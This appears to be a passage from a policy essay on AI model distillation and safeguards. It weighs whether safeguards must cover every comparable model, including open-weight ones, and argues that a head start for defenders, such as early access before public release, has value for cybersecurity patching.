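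Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. The record so far suggests that developers can make copying slower and more expensive, which would still be useful if it lengthened the lag.

### Covering every model or buying time

One view is that safeguards matter only if they cover every comparable model, because otherwise they inconvenience honest users while determined attackers switch to an unguarded one. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test their models in combination with others and repeat the tests whenever a new model appears.

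Covering every model would be very difficult. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so US rules alone can't cover them all, and users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Governments would probably have to persuade developers to keep certain knowledge out of their models or withhold the most dangerous weights. This has drawbacks, because open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs, save money and avoid depending on a provider that could withdraw it. AISI argues for balancing these benefits against the risks.

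The other view is that a delay is useful even if every capability eventually spreads. The argument is most convincing for hacking. If defenders can use a new model to find software flaws several months before attackers have an equivalent, they can fix many of those flaws first. Anthropic makes this possible by giving trusted organisations a less restricted version of its best model. The argument is weaker for biology, where new vaccines or protective equipment may take years to develop and distribute.

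Both views have merit, but only the delay is available now, and its value depends on how people use it. If nobody patches the software, a four-month lag only postpones the attacks. Without improving any safeguard, a developer can lengthen defenders' head start by giving them the model before its public release. Two months of early access plus a four-month lag after release would give them six months to prepare.
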